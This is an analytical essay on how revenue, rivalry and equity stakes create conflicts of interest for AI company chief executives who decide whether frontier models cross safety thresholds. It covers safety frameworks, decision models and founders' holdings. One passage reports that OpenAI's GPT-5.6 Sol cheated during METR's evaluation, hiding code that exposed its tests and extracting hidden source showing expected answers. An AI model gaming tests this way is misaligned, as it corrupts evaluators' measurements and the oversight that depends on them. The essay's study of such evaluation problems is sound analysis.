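# Revenue, rivalry and equity as conflicts of interest for AI company chief executives

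## What does a chief executive decide about model safety, and what makes an interest a conflict?

The chief executive of a leading AI company has to bring in revenue, raise money and keep up with rivals, and often also has the final say on whether a new AI model is too dangerous to release. A conflict of interest exists when a person's possible gain could distort a judgement they owe to others. Critics of the industry argue that AI chief executives make safety decisions under several such conflicts at once. This argument is based on who owns shares, who needs money by when, and who approves releases, so it can hold even if no one has behaved badly. The ideas for judging it come mostly from medicine and company law, where people have argued for decades about doctors with stakes in the drugs they test and directors who do business with their own firms.

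### Models, thresholds and safeguards

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable in existence when it is built. Such a model can write software, explain laboratory methods and carry out long tasks on a computer, and each of those skills would also help someone who wanted to do harm. In response, developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one.

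A threshold is a description, written in advance, of an ability that would make a model seriously dangerous if the company took no precautions. The precautions, called safeguards, are security against theft of the model, limits on who may use it, and monitoring of what users do with it. A threshold determination is the decision about whether a model has reached a threshold, and it settles whether the company must have the safeguards working before it can sell the model.

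Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, meaningful help towards making a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI measures this help against the tools available in 2021, so repeating what a search engine would have found then does not count. Before launching a model, staff run automated tests that cover the making of a biological weapon from the first idea to its release, including troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI decides in advance which scores count as a warning. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, which can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or tests by outsiders.

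If a model has crossed the "High" threshold, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of "severe harm", which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model reaches the next threshold, "Critical", OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

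Finding that a model may be dangerous costs a company money. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model at that level can, roughly, find unknown flaws in secure systems or attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Although OpenAI had made no final determination, it stopped work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, OpenAI acknowledged that its new safety requirements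 slow its releases.

### Who signs

Companies differ over who decides. At OpenAI, the leadership can approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and OpenAI has defined "leadership" as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision under the policy in force until February 2026. Anthropic then rewrote the policy, and its public change log (Anthropic, 2026) lists no new decision-maker. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* assigns the decision to two officers who rank below the chief executive. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), an unnamed "appropriate governance function" accepts or refuses the risk. xAI (2026) promises "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence" but does not say who will make it.

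| Company | Framework | Who makes the determination | Chief executive's written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.3 (May 2026) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under version 2; the log shows no later change | Joint final say, under version 2 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025), which OpenAI is rewriting | Safety Advisory Group finds and recommends; leadership accepts or rejects | Final say, in person or through a designate |
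| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | An unnamed governance function | Not stated |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | None in the procedure |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (June 2026) | Not stated | Not stated |

So it is close to literally true that the chief executive decides at OpenAI and, going by the last explicit wording, at Anthropic. Whether this holds at Google DeepMind and xAI is a guess. Meta differs less than it appears to, because officers who work under a chief executive know what the chief executive wants. In its report card *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns on AI risk, asked OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group and asked Google DeepMind to establish clear decision-making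 authority.

### A condition, and not an offence

Most later writers start from the definition in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, which Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher at Harvard, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1993. Thompson separates a primary interest, which a professional's role determines (the patient's health, the validity of a study), from a secondary interest such as money. He defines a conflict of interest as a set of conditions under which the secondary interest tends to unduly influence judgement about the primary one. The secondary interest can be legitimate, as a doctor's wish to earn a living is, but it becomes a problem when it has more weight than it should in a decision about a patient.

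The Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies, adopted this scheme in *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009), with one important change of wording. Thompson wrote of a tendency, while the institute wrote of circumstances that create a risk. A risk may never materialize, so a person can have a conflict of interest and still judge well. A US federal judge who owns a single share in a company may not hear that company's case, and nobody treats the judge's withdrawal as an admission of bias.

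Thompson's practical reason for looking at circumstances was that outsiders can seldom tell whether money swayed a judgement. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability under its framework, saying that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that one had to wonder whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". OpenAI's explanation and Etzioni's suspicion both fit the public facts. Outsiders cannot inspect the motives of whoever approved the change, but they can establish how much that person stood to gain and how free the choice was.

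Thompson and the institute grade a conflict by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Undue influence becomes more likely as the secondary interest grows, as the tie behind it becomes closer and longer-standing, and as the decision leaves more latitude. The harm depends on how important the primary interest is, how many people the decision affects and how far anyone can hold the decision-maker to account. The effect of an interest's size depends on latitude. Even a modest interest can influence the decision when a result is borderline and informed, disinterested people could disagree about it, but a fortune in shares has no room to do so when a model falls far short of every warning score.

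### Five interests, and whose gain they are

When a chief executive decides whether a model has crossed a safety threshold, the primary interest is judging the danger correctly, because that is what the company has promised the public. Five secondary interests can influence that judgment.

Company shares make the chief executive richer when the company's valuation rises, and delaying a model can hold the valuation down. Outside investments in chip makers, data centres or start-ups that build on AI gain value when the whole industry grows quickly, however much of the company the executive owns. Delays also make revenue targets harder to meet, because an unreleased model earns nothing after the company has already spent money training it. Fundraising adds a deadline, because investors put in money on the promise of the next model, and a company that spends more than it earns has to show them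 one before its cash runs out. Whether rivalry, the fifth interest, creates a conflict is disputed, since a chief executive may hurry out of a wish to win or out of a sincere belief that the world is safer with the more careful company in front.

Shares and outside investments benefit the executive personally. Revenue and new funding go to the company, but even an executive with no shares or investments is responsible for both. People tend to associate conflicts of interest with personal financial gain, and company law treats them similarly, with some qualifications.

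In Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, officers and directors owe their company a duty of loyalty, which means they must not put their own interests ahead of the company's. The textbook case is *Guth v. Loft* (1939). Charles Guth, the president of Loft, a candy company, used Loft's money and staff to build up the Pepsi-Cola business for himself, and the Delaware courts made him hand it over. If he had instead sold a harmful drink to raise Loft's sales, his loyalty would not have come into question. The duty protects a company from its managers, and other law, such as product liability and regulation, protects the public from the company.

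Even the executive's own shares mostly do not count as a conflict. Delaware courts look for a benefit that the other shareholders do not share, and a rise in the share price benefits all of them. An outside investment is more likely to count, especially when the company does business with the firm invested in. Company lawyers usually see a large shareholding as a cure for disloyalty, because the manager then wants what the owners want. But the safety threshold exists to protect other people, including those who might die in an attack that the model made possible, and tying the manager more closely to the owners is no comfort to them.

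Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, whose directors must by law weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of those affected by the company's conduct. Since 2020, Delaware law has provided that owning shares does not by itself give directors a conflict of interest when they do this weighing.

The duty of loyalty also covers some failures to prevent public harm. Delaware courts count it as disloyal when directors make no good-faith attempt to monitor the company's gravest legal risks. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court let such a claim proceed against directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose contaminated ice cream had killed three people. But that rule is aimed at directors who fail to monitor, not at a chief executive who reads a full test report, thinks about it and decides a close result in favour of release.

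Medicine defines conflicts of interest more broadly. The Institute of Medicine's report also covers institutional conflicts, in which a hospital's or university's own finances endanger its duties to patients and research. By that standard, an AI company's revenue is a secondary interest in a threshold determination even when the person who signs it earns a flat salary. The broader definition fits here because a safety framework is a promise to the public, not to shareholders.

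### The objection and the basic reply

Critics can make their case without accusing anyone of bad faith. A chief executive who finds that a model has crossed a threshold immediately loses months of sales, possibly a funding round or the lead over a rival, and part of a personal fortune. One who wrongly finds that it has not crossed usually loses nothing, because most lapses are never exploited by a capable attacker, and when one is, strangers bear most of the harm. Since the test results leave room for honest disagreement, even a decent and intelligent person who spends years in that position will tend to decide close calls in favor of finding the model below the threshold. Other fields do not allow this arrangement; a drug company, for example, does not approve its own drug. On this view, a company's claim that its model is below the threshold should carry no weight beyond the evidence published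 with it.

Defenders of executive shareholding reply that a catastrophe would ruin the chief executive too. A model that helped to kill thousands of people would bring lawsuits, criminal inquiries and very possibly the end of the company, and the shares that make up most of the executive's wealth would become worthless. On this view, the shareholding gives the executive a financial reason to behave well.

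Suppose a company is worth *V*, delaying a release would cost it a fraction *d* of that value, and releasing without safeguards carries a probability *p* of a catastrophe that wipes the company out. An executive who owns a share *s* and cares only about money gains *sdV* by not delaying and expects to lose *psV*. Because *s* cancels, the executive profits on average from release whenever *p* is below *d*, whatever the size of the stake. If the catastrophe would also do harm *H* to everyone else, someone who counted all the losses would release only if *p* were below *dV*/(*V* + *H*).

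Suppose that delay costs 2 per cent of the value of a company worth 500 billion dollars. The executive will then accept up to a 2 per cent risk of a catastrophe that destroys the company. If the catastrophe also costs outsiders 500 billion, counting their losses lowers the acceptable risk to 1 per cent. But OpenAI's Critical level for biology concerns weapons that could kill millions. At the roughly ten million dollars per life that American regulators use, five million deaths come to 50 trillion dollars. Counting that loss lowers the acceptable risk to about 0.02 per cent, a hundredth of the executive's limit. This calculation omits the public's gains from having the model sooner and the executive's fear of disgrace or death, both of which would narrow the gap. The reply is still much stronger for disasters that cost about as much as the company is worth than for the largest ones.

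Whatever numbers are chosen, the calculation also takes *p* as given. But *p* depends on how dangerous the model is, which is the question a threshold determination has to answer. Fear of ruin will restrain an executive who believes the risk is 3 per cent, but not one who has sincerely come to believe the same risk is 0.1 per cent. The reply therefore answers the charge that chief executives knowingly gamble with other people's lives, but not the charge that their interests shift their estimate of the odds, which is the only one of the two that Thompson's definition requires.

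## How much room for judgement does a borderline threshold decision leave?

A financial interest can shift an executive's estimate of the danger only as far as the evidence leaves room for judgement. Tests of a frontier model seldom produce a probability, so somebody has to decide yes or no from scores and expert opinions. Anthropic published a long account of one such decision in June 2026, when it released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that block dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, the same model without those filters, went to a small group of vetted partners.

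Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for the pair that the unfiltered model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" working on chemical or biological weapons. It judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons of this kind, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models.

### The wording of the threshold

Whether those two statements are consistent depends on how Anthropic words the threshold, which it had changed two weeks earlier. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, a model reached the novel-weapons threshold if it could "significantly help threat actors", such as a moderately funded team with expert backing, to make and use weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Under the wording Anthropic adopted on 26 May, a model reaches the threshold if a well-resourced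 team could use the model to do the whole job, from designing the agent to spreading it, instead of having to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

The June sentence about well-resourced actors looks close to an admission that Mythos 5 had crossed the April threshold, but the April text also required damage far beyond that of COVID-19, and Anthropic did not say that the model could help cause damage on that scale. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, requires only harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. That change makes the threshold easier to reach, though Anthropic has made it harder to reach in another respect.

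Anthropic had a fair reason to drop "significantly help", which could describe a good textbook. But the new wording is also loose, because the policy leaves open how many kinds of expert a model must be able to replace. Anthropic conceded that Mythos 5 may already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas, and cleared it partly because it cannot replace experts in most areas. A team that lacked only one specialist would need the model to replace only that one.

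Anthropic wrote in its change log that it was revising the threshold to track the danger better. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, it called the new text a clarification and said that its past reasons for clearing models would still hold. (*RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, quotes the passage.) None of those past decisions had been as close as the one on Mythos 5. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose such changes to the policy, which the board must approve, and also have the final say on Anthropic's periodic risk reports.

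Early complaints about this arrangement included one from a reader commenting on *Anthropic's Updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post about the October 2024 version. The reader objected that a policy so ambiguous, and "beset with such egregious conflicts of interest", was far too weak for the risks Anthropic itself described.

### The tests and the burden of proof

Anthropic's strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold came from an exercise in plant biology. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist pairs outscored all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the same work would have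 taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

That looks very much like the substitution described in the threshold, but there were only six pairs. If all six had been equally good, generalists would still have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. Anthropic also doesn't mention any pairs who worked without the model, so it is unclear how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

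Other results supported clearing the model. In a trial where five teams of three planned a catastrophic biological attack, every plan had critical gaps. Reviewers found that the model rarely proposed anything new, and that it would carry out a flawed plan even after identifying the flaw. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether any of the designs would work.

Anthropic then discounted the impressive results for two general reasons. AI systems tend to do worse in real work than on well-specified tests, and ordinary users get less out of a model than skilled testers do. Both points are reasonable, but Anthropic did not estimate how large either discount should be, and a developer could apply the same reasoning to almost any alarming score.

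Anthropic also set the burden of proof differently for known and novel weapons. For known weapons, it wrote that it would place the model over the threshold "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". For novel weapons, a model "near the border" stayed below the threshold. The evidence on known weapons may have been stronger. Assuming the worst was also less of a burden there, because Anthropic had switched on the matching safeguards as a precaution in 2025 and kept them running.

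The novel-weapons finding made less practical difference than one might expect. Anthropic gave Fable 5 new filters on advanced biology anyway, which is much of what its policy would have required had the finding gone the other way. A finding that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold would mainly have exposed a gap in security. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model protect it from theft by well-resourced attackers, but says it cannot promise to do so unilaterally. It also admitted that a determined state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unfiltered model. In September Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that the successor, Mythos 5.1, had not crossed the same threshold, and kept the same biological safeguards on the public version.

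### The twofold speed-up

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace the company's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI brings about a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic defines this as doubling the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much as two normally would. If better algorithms and more computing power together normally bring a ninefold improvement in a year, doubling the rate would bring an 81-fold one. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

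To apply this test, somebody has to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, which nobody can observe, and then judge whether AI, rather than extra staff or computing power, plausibly caused the difference. Anthropic made the test stricter between April and July. Progress must now be twice both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate recorded before AI contributed much. Further acceleration must also look likely, where previously it only had to be possible.

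For Mythos 5, Anthropic relied partly on an index that boils many benchmark scores down to one number. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 and the best version of its predecessor, Mythos Preview, 158.9. Both lie above the older trend line by a similar amount. Anthropic took this to mean one jump followed by normal progress, since progress that fed on itself should have carried the newer model further from the line. The difficulty is that the two models came out only about two months apart. They differ by 2.4 points, and each score has a margin of error of roughly three to four points, so the index could hardly have told a normal spring from one at double speed. (Some of the error may cancel, because Anthropic fits all its models together.)

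Anthropic designed its automated research tests to rule the danger out, reasoning that a model that failed them could not speed up research much. Mythos 5 beat the top human level on all but one, so the tests could not rule it out, and the company no longer relies on them. It also used internal measures of how much AI speeds up its own staff, but has published only some of them, citing competition.

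Anthropic relied most on the experience of its staff, who did not think Mythos 5 was close to replacing senior researchers. In February it had written that ruling out an earlier version of the research threshold took assessments "more subjective than we would like". To support the staff's impression of Mythos 5, it published faults from a sample of 886 everyday uses. The most common fault it illustrated, stating an unchecked guess as fact, appeared in 41 of them, or under 5 per cent. Some readers will conclude from this that the model cannot be left to work alone, while others will think that some human colleagues do worse.

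METR also tested the model on 38 hard software tasks. It could not establish an upper limit on what the model can do, but thought the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks. This finding is relevant to whether the model could replace staff, but hardly at all to whether progress had doubled.

### Scoring a model that cheats

Room for judgement remains even when an outside non-profit does the measuring. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model can complete half the time (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. On one task, it hid code in its trial submissions that exposed the tests it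 would face, and on another it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40). Leaving out the attempts in which it cheated gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. At 11.3 hours, Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, a rival's model from February, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

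Each rule has a case for it. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure makes sense to a customer who wants to know how useful the model is, because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task. Counting it as a success makes sense to somebody assessing danger, who cares more about the most the model could do, because finding a way to the hidden answers takes skill. Leaving the attempts out sounds neutral, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. If a framework had set a threshold at 40 hours, one working week, METR's usual rule would put Sol below it and the alternatives would put Sol above it. A developer who picked the rule after seeing the scores would in effect have picked the result.

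METR considered none of the figures robust. It judged Sol to be below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement based instead on the long-run trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post, but METR reported that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

### A decision model

A person who has weighed all this has a rough probability *p* that the model has crossed the threshold, and must decide how high *p* has to be before acting on it. (The probability of a catastrophe is a different quantity.) Let *L* be the loss from wrongly clearing a model that has crossed, and *D* the loss from needlessly delaying one that has not. The expected loss is *pL* from clearing the model and (1 − *p*)*D* from declaring the threshold crossed. A disinterested person therefore declares it crossed when *p* exceeds *D*/(*D*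 + *L*).

If the decider feels the harm of delay *k* times as strongly and bears only a share *s* of the loss, the cut-off becomes *kD*/(*kD* + *sL*). The table shows this cut-off for *D* = 1 and *L* = 99, which makes wrongly clearing a model 99 times as bad as needlessly delaying it.

| Decider | *k* | *s* | Cut-off for *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| Feels delay three times as strongly | 3 | 1 | 2.9% |
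| Bears a tenth of the loss | 1 | 0.1 | 9.2% |
| Both | 3 | 0.1 | 23% |

These numbers are assumed for easy arithmetic and describe no real executive. The interests change the outcome only when *p* lies between the two cut-offs. At 0.5 per cent, both a disinterested person and the most conflicted one in the table clear the model, and at 40 per cent both declare the threshold crossed. At 10 per cent, the conflicted person releases the model and the disinterested one holds it back.

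That assumes the two of them agree about *p*. If the conflicted decider also reads the evidence too favourably, and sees half the probability a disinterested person would, the true probability has to reach about 47 per cent before they act. The halving is another assumption, and how far money bends people's reading of evidence is a question for experiments. But the two effects multiply, and the misreading is harder to police, because outsiders can hold a company to a published cut-off but can't easily audit an honest impression of ambiguous results.

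Discretion enters the formula at different points. Rewording a threshold changes the event whose probability is *p*. Choosing tests, discounting their results and deciding how to score cheating all change the value of *p*. The burden of proof is the cut-off for *p*. A company that declares a threshold crossed only when this is more likely than not has a cut-off of 50 per cent, which is correct only if wrongly clearing a model is no worse than needlessly delaying it. A company that acts because it cannot rule out a crossing, as OpenAI did with Astra, has a much lower cut-off.

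Anthropic gave no probability for Mythos 5. A model near a threshold could still be certain to fall short of it, but the company's own doubts suggest a *p* well above 1 per cent. With the assumed losses, a disinterested person would then have declared the threshold crossed. If the new biology filters removed four-fifths of the loss from wrong clearance, *L* would fall to about 20 and the disinterested cut-off would rise to about 5 per cent. The filters were already built, though, so declaring the threshold crossed would also have been less burdensome, which lowers the cut-off again. On these numbers the decision to clear Mythos 5 looks hard to defend. But someone who thought wrong clearance only five times as bad as needless delay would have a cut-off of 17 per cent and might reasonably defend it.

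Outside critics have often accepted Anthropic's conclusions while faulting its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the model that Anthropic released in February 2026, thought the release was correct but wrote that the company's process "is breaking down". Mahajan, in *Parv Mahajan's Shortform*, found "serious rigor issues" in the chemical and biological section of the card for Claude Opus 5 but agreed with its conclusions. If they are right, those models were probably not close enough to the threshold for a conflict of interest to decide the outcome. Their agreement on those models is less reassuring about Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered a closer call than any before it.

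### The incentive to declare too early

A company can also gain by declaring that a model has crossed a threshold when it has not. Customers and investors will conclude that a model too dangerous to sell freely must be powerful. Alarming findings also strengthen the case for strict regulation, which a rich company can afford more easily than a small rival. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, over fears of misuse, and critics accused it of seeking publicity. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

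If declaring a model dangerous gains the decider prestige worth *G*, the cut-off falls to (*kD* − *G*)/(*kD* + *sL*). For the most conflicted decider in the table, who gives a needless delay a weight of 3, a gain of 1 lowers the cut-off from 23 to about 16 per cent. A gain of about 2.9 would bring it back to the disinterested decider's 1 per cent, and with any gain above 3 the decider would declare every model dangerous. So prestige can offset the commercial interest, but only if it is worth nearly as much to the decider as avoiding the delay. That is most likely when the safeguards are already running and a declaration delays nothing.

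Needless caution also harms people outside the company. Anthropic admitted in its launch post for Fable 5 that its safeguards were stricter than ideal and sometimes blocked harmless requests, so some of *D* falls on biologists doing ordinary research. If a company exaggerated a danger for publicity, its next warning would also be easier to ignore.

A company can gain most of the prestige of crossing a threshold without formally declaring that it has. Anthropic told the public that Mythos 5 was its most capable model, that it could help well-resourced attackers, and that it was close to the threshold but below it. This need not have been deliberate. But a company that can look powerful either way has little reason to take on the burdens of a declaration for the sake of prestige.

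## How much of a chief executive's wealth rides on the company's valuation?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gains or loses roughly $240 million each time the company's share price moves by a dollar. The change in an executive's wealth for a given change in the share price is called wealth sensitivity. Until late 2026, outsiders could only guess at Amodei's, because Anthropic was a private company whose price changed when it raised money. It then went public, which under American law required it to publish its founders' holdings. Its share price now reacts within minutes to news such as a delayed model.

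### Anthropic's founders

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026. The next day they opened on the Nasdaq at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). By 23 November they had fallen to $87.64.

The number of shares Amodei owns is a little less certain. Anthropic's first filing, in October, listed about 240.6 million for him, fewer than for five of his six co-founders, Mint reported. An amended filing lists 245,259,100. Financial Express, which reprinted the table, noted that the founders' totals include some stock options and restricted stock units (promises of shares at a later date), and that Amodei's includes shares he only votes on behalf of their owners. He doesn't profit from those shares, so his own holding may be closer to the lower figure, but the two figures differ by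 less than 2 per cent.

Using the amended figure, each $1 rise in the share price was worth about $245 million to Amodei, and the first day's rise of $14.17 was worth about $3.5 billion. WOKV's *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?* reports that each founder planned to sell about $250 million of stock in the offering. Existing holders sold 23.6 million shares in all. If the seven founders sold all of those in equal amounts, which fits the plan, Amodei sold about 3.4 million shares and kept about 242 million, nearly 99 per cent of his stake.

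His remaining shares amount to about 3.2 per cent of the company's voting stock. But Anthropic has also issued billions of non-voting shares, mostly to business partners. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives a total of 13.4 billion outstanding shares of both kinds, so he owns about 1.8 per cent of the company.

In May, when private investors paid about $59 a share, Amodei's holding was worth about $14 billion. It was worth $23.5 billion at the end of the first day of trading and $21.2 billion two trading days later. Fortune and MarketWatch report closing prices for 20 November that differ by 61 cents, which changes the value of his holding by about $150 million.

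Suppose again that delaying a model costs the company 2 per cent of its value. At the first day's closing price, Amodei would lose about $470 million. He lost about $2 billion on the second day of trading without making any decision, and someone who can tolerate that might not be deterred by the smaller loss from a delay. But he might find a loss harder to accept when he has to choose it.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, and argued that its stronger finances strengthened its resolve (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The money does give Anthropic less reason to hurry for lack of cash, but it doesn't reduce any incentive the founders have to hurry because of their own shares.

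Jared Kaplan, a co-founder whom Anthropic named Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, also has a stake in the company's threshold determinations, since he holds about 242 million shares. Under the policy that required both his and Amodei's agreement, the two people who signed therefore had nearly identical financial interests.

Employees also have a financial interest in the company's valuation. Cameron (2026) reported in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* that Anthropic's staff held about 1.8 billion options and 1.1 billion other share awards. At the first day's close these were worth over $270 billion, an average of some $50 million for each of about 5,300 employees, though holdings varied widely. When Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, it relied most on the impressions of staff like these. A 2 per cent fall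 in the share price would cost an employee with $10 million in shares $200,000, which is a small fraction of a founder's loss but could still be a year's pay.

### Founders and hired managers elsewhere

In 1990 the economists Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy estimated that the head of a large American company typically gained about $3.25 for every $1,000 that its shareholders gained. Amodei gains about $18 per $1,000. The amounts for the heads of the other large developers range from far below that to far above it. The figures for Meta, Tesla and Alphabet in the table are approximate and use share prices at the end of 2025. Musk's row leaves out his options and awards he has not yet earned.

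| Executive | Company | Holding | Gain per $1,000 of company value | Gain from a 1 per cent price rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic (19 November 2026) | 242 million shares, $23.5 billion | $18 | $235 million |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 340 million shares, $225 billion | $135 | $2.2 billion |
| Elon Musk | Tesla | 410 million shares, $185 billion | $120 | $1.8 billion |
| Sundar Pichai | Alphabet | About 0.02 per cent, $0.8 billion | $0.20 | $8 million |

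A 1 per cent fall in Meta's value would cost Zuckerberg nearly ten times as much as a 1 per cent fall in Anthropic's would cost Amodei. But Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so a late AI model should reduce its value by a smaller percentage than it would reduce Anthropic's, since Anthropic sells little else. If a delay cost Meta 0.2 per cent of its value and Anthropic 2 per cent, each man would lose roughly $450 million. Meta's written procedure also leaves the determination to two of Zuckerberg's subordinates.

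Musk's largest interest is in SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company xAI in early 2026 and listed in June. Reports before the merger put his stake in SpaceX at around two-fifths. SpaceX ended its first day of trading worth more than Anthropic's $1.3 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026), so even a one-third stake would have been worth more than $430 billion. SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet, so a decision to hold back one of xAI's models would affect its valuation much less than a similar decision would affect that of a company like Anthropic.

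Pichai, whom Google hired as a product manager in 2004, has a smaller stake than most chief executives in Jensen and Murphy's study. Alphabet does not publish the holdings of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, so outsiders cannot calculate them. Sam Altman has said he holds no shares in OpenAI, although its president, Greg Brockman, has a stake worth billions.

Suppose an executive owns a share *s* of a company worth *V*. Delaying a model would cost the company a fraction *d* of its value, and releasing it now carries a probability *p* of ruining the company. An executive who cares only about money releases the model when *d* is greater than *p*, whatever the size of the stake. The stake matters if the executive would also give up a sum of money *M*, which does not grow with the shareholding, to avoid exposing strangers to the risk. The executive then releases the model when *s*(*d*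 − *p*)*V* is greater than *M*.

If a company is worth $1.27 trillion, with a delay cost of 2 per cent and a 0.1 per cent chance of ruin, an executive with Amodei's share would hold the model back only if their scruples were worth at least about $430 million to them. With Pichai's tiny share of the same company, the figure would be about $5 million. Many people with hundreds of millions of dollars would give up $5 million to avoid a small chance of killing thousands, but it is harder to say how many would give up $430 million.

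### Options and performance awards

A shareholder keeps losing money as the share price falls, until it reaches zero. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price agreed in advance, called the strike price, and it is worth exercising only while the share trades above that price. Someone holding an option with a strike price of $83 gains $14 when the share reaches $97, but gains nothing whether the share falls to $80 or to zero.

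Holding options rather than shares changes which risks look attractive. Suppose a cautious decision would leave the share price at $90 for certain, while a reckless one offers a 90 per cent chance of $100 and a 10 per cent chance of zero. The average is $90 either way, so a shareholder who cares only about the average has no preference. Someone with an option to buy at $83 gains $7 from the cautious decision and an average of $15.30 from the reckless one.

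The options that Anthropic's staff hold are much less dangerous than this because their average strike price is $2.91. The share price would have to fall 97 per cent from its first close before the typical option stopped losing value, so these options behave like shares at almost any share price. An option granted today at the market price would have the full lopsided effect.

Some awards to chief executives work like options even when the company pays them in shares. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved an award to Musk of up to about 424 million shares in twelve steps. He earns nothing from it until Tesla is worth $2 trillion, and the last step requires $8.5 trillion. Each step also requires a business result, such as delivering a million robots. If Tesla fell from $1.5 trillion to $1 trillion, Musk would only become less likely to earn the award, while the shares he already owns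 would lose a third of their value. The award rewards him for releasing Tesla's own AI products quickly, but it has little to do with xAI's models, which belong to SpaceX.

Pichai's three-year pay package from March 2026 is worth up to about $690 million, which is small beside a founder's fortune but large beside his present holding. Much of the stock in it depends on how Alphabet's return to shareholders compares with the returns of the other companies in the S&P 100 index, which include Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia. He can receive between zero and double the target number of those shares. A safety pause that every company observed would hardly affect Alphabet's ranking, but a pause by Google alone could lower it.

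### When the founders can sell

Insiders usually agree not to sell their shares for a period after a listing, known as a lock-up. *Shares eligible for future sale*, model prospectus wording from the American law firm Cooley, sets 180 days for directors, officers and nearly every other holder. Anthropic's founders accepted 365 days, or until just after the company publishes its third-quarter 2027 results if that comes sooner. They may transfer up to 29 per cent of their holdings after the first-quarter results or on day 180, whichever is earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. For Amodei, that would be about 70 million shares, worth $6 billion at the price on 23 November.

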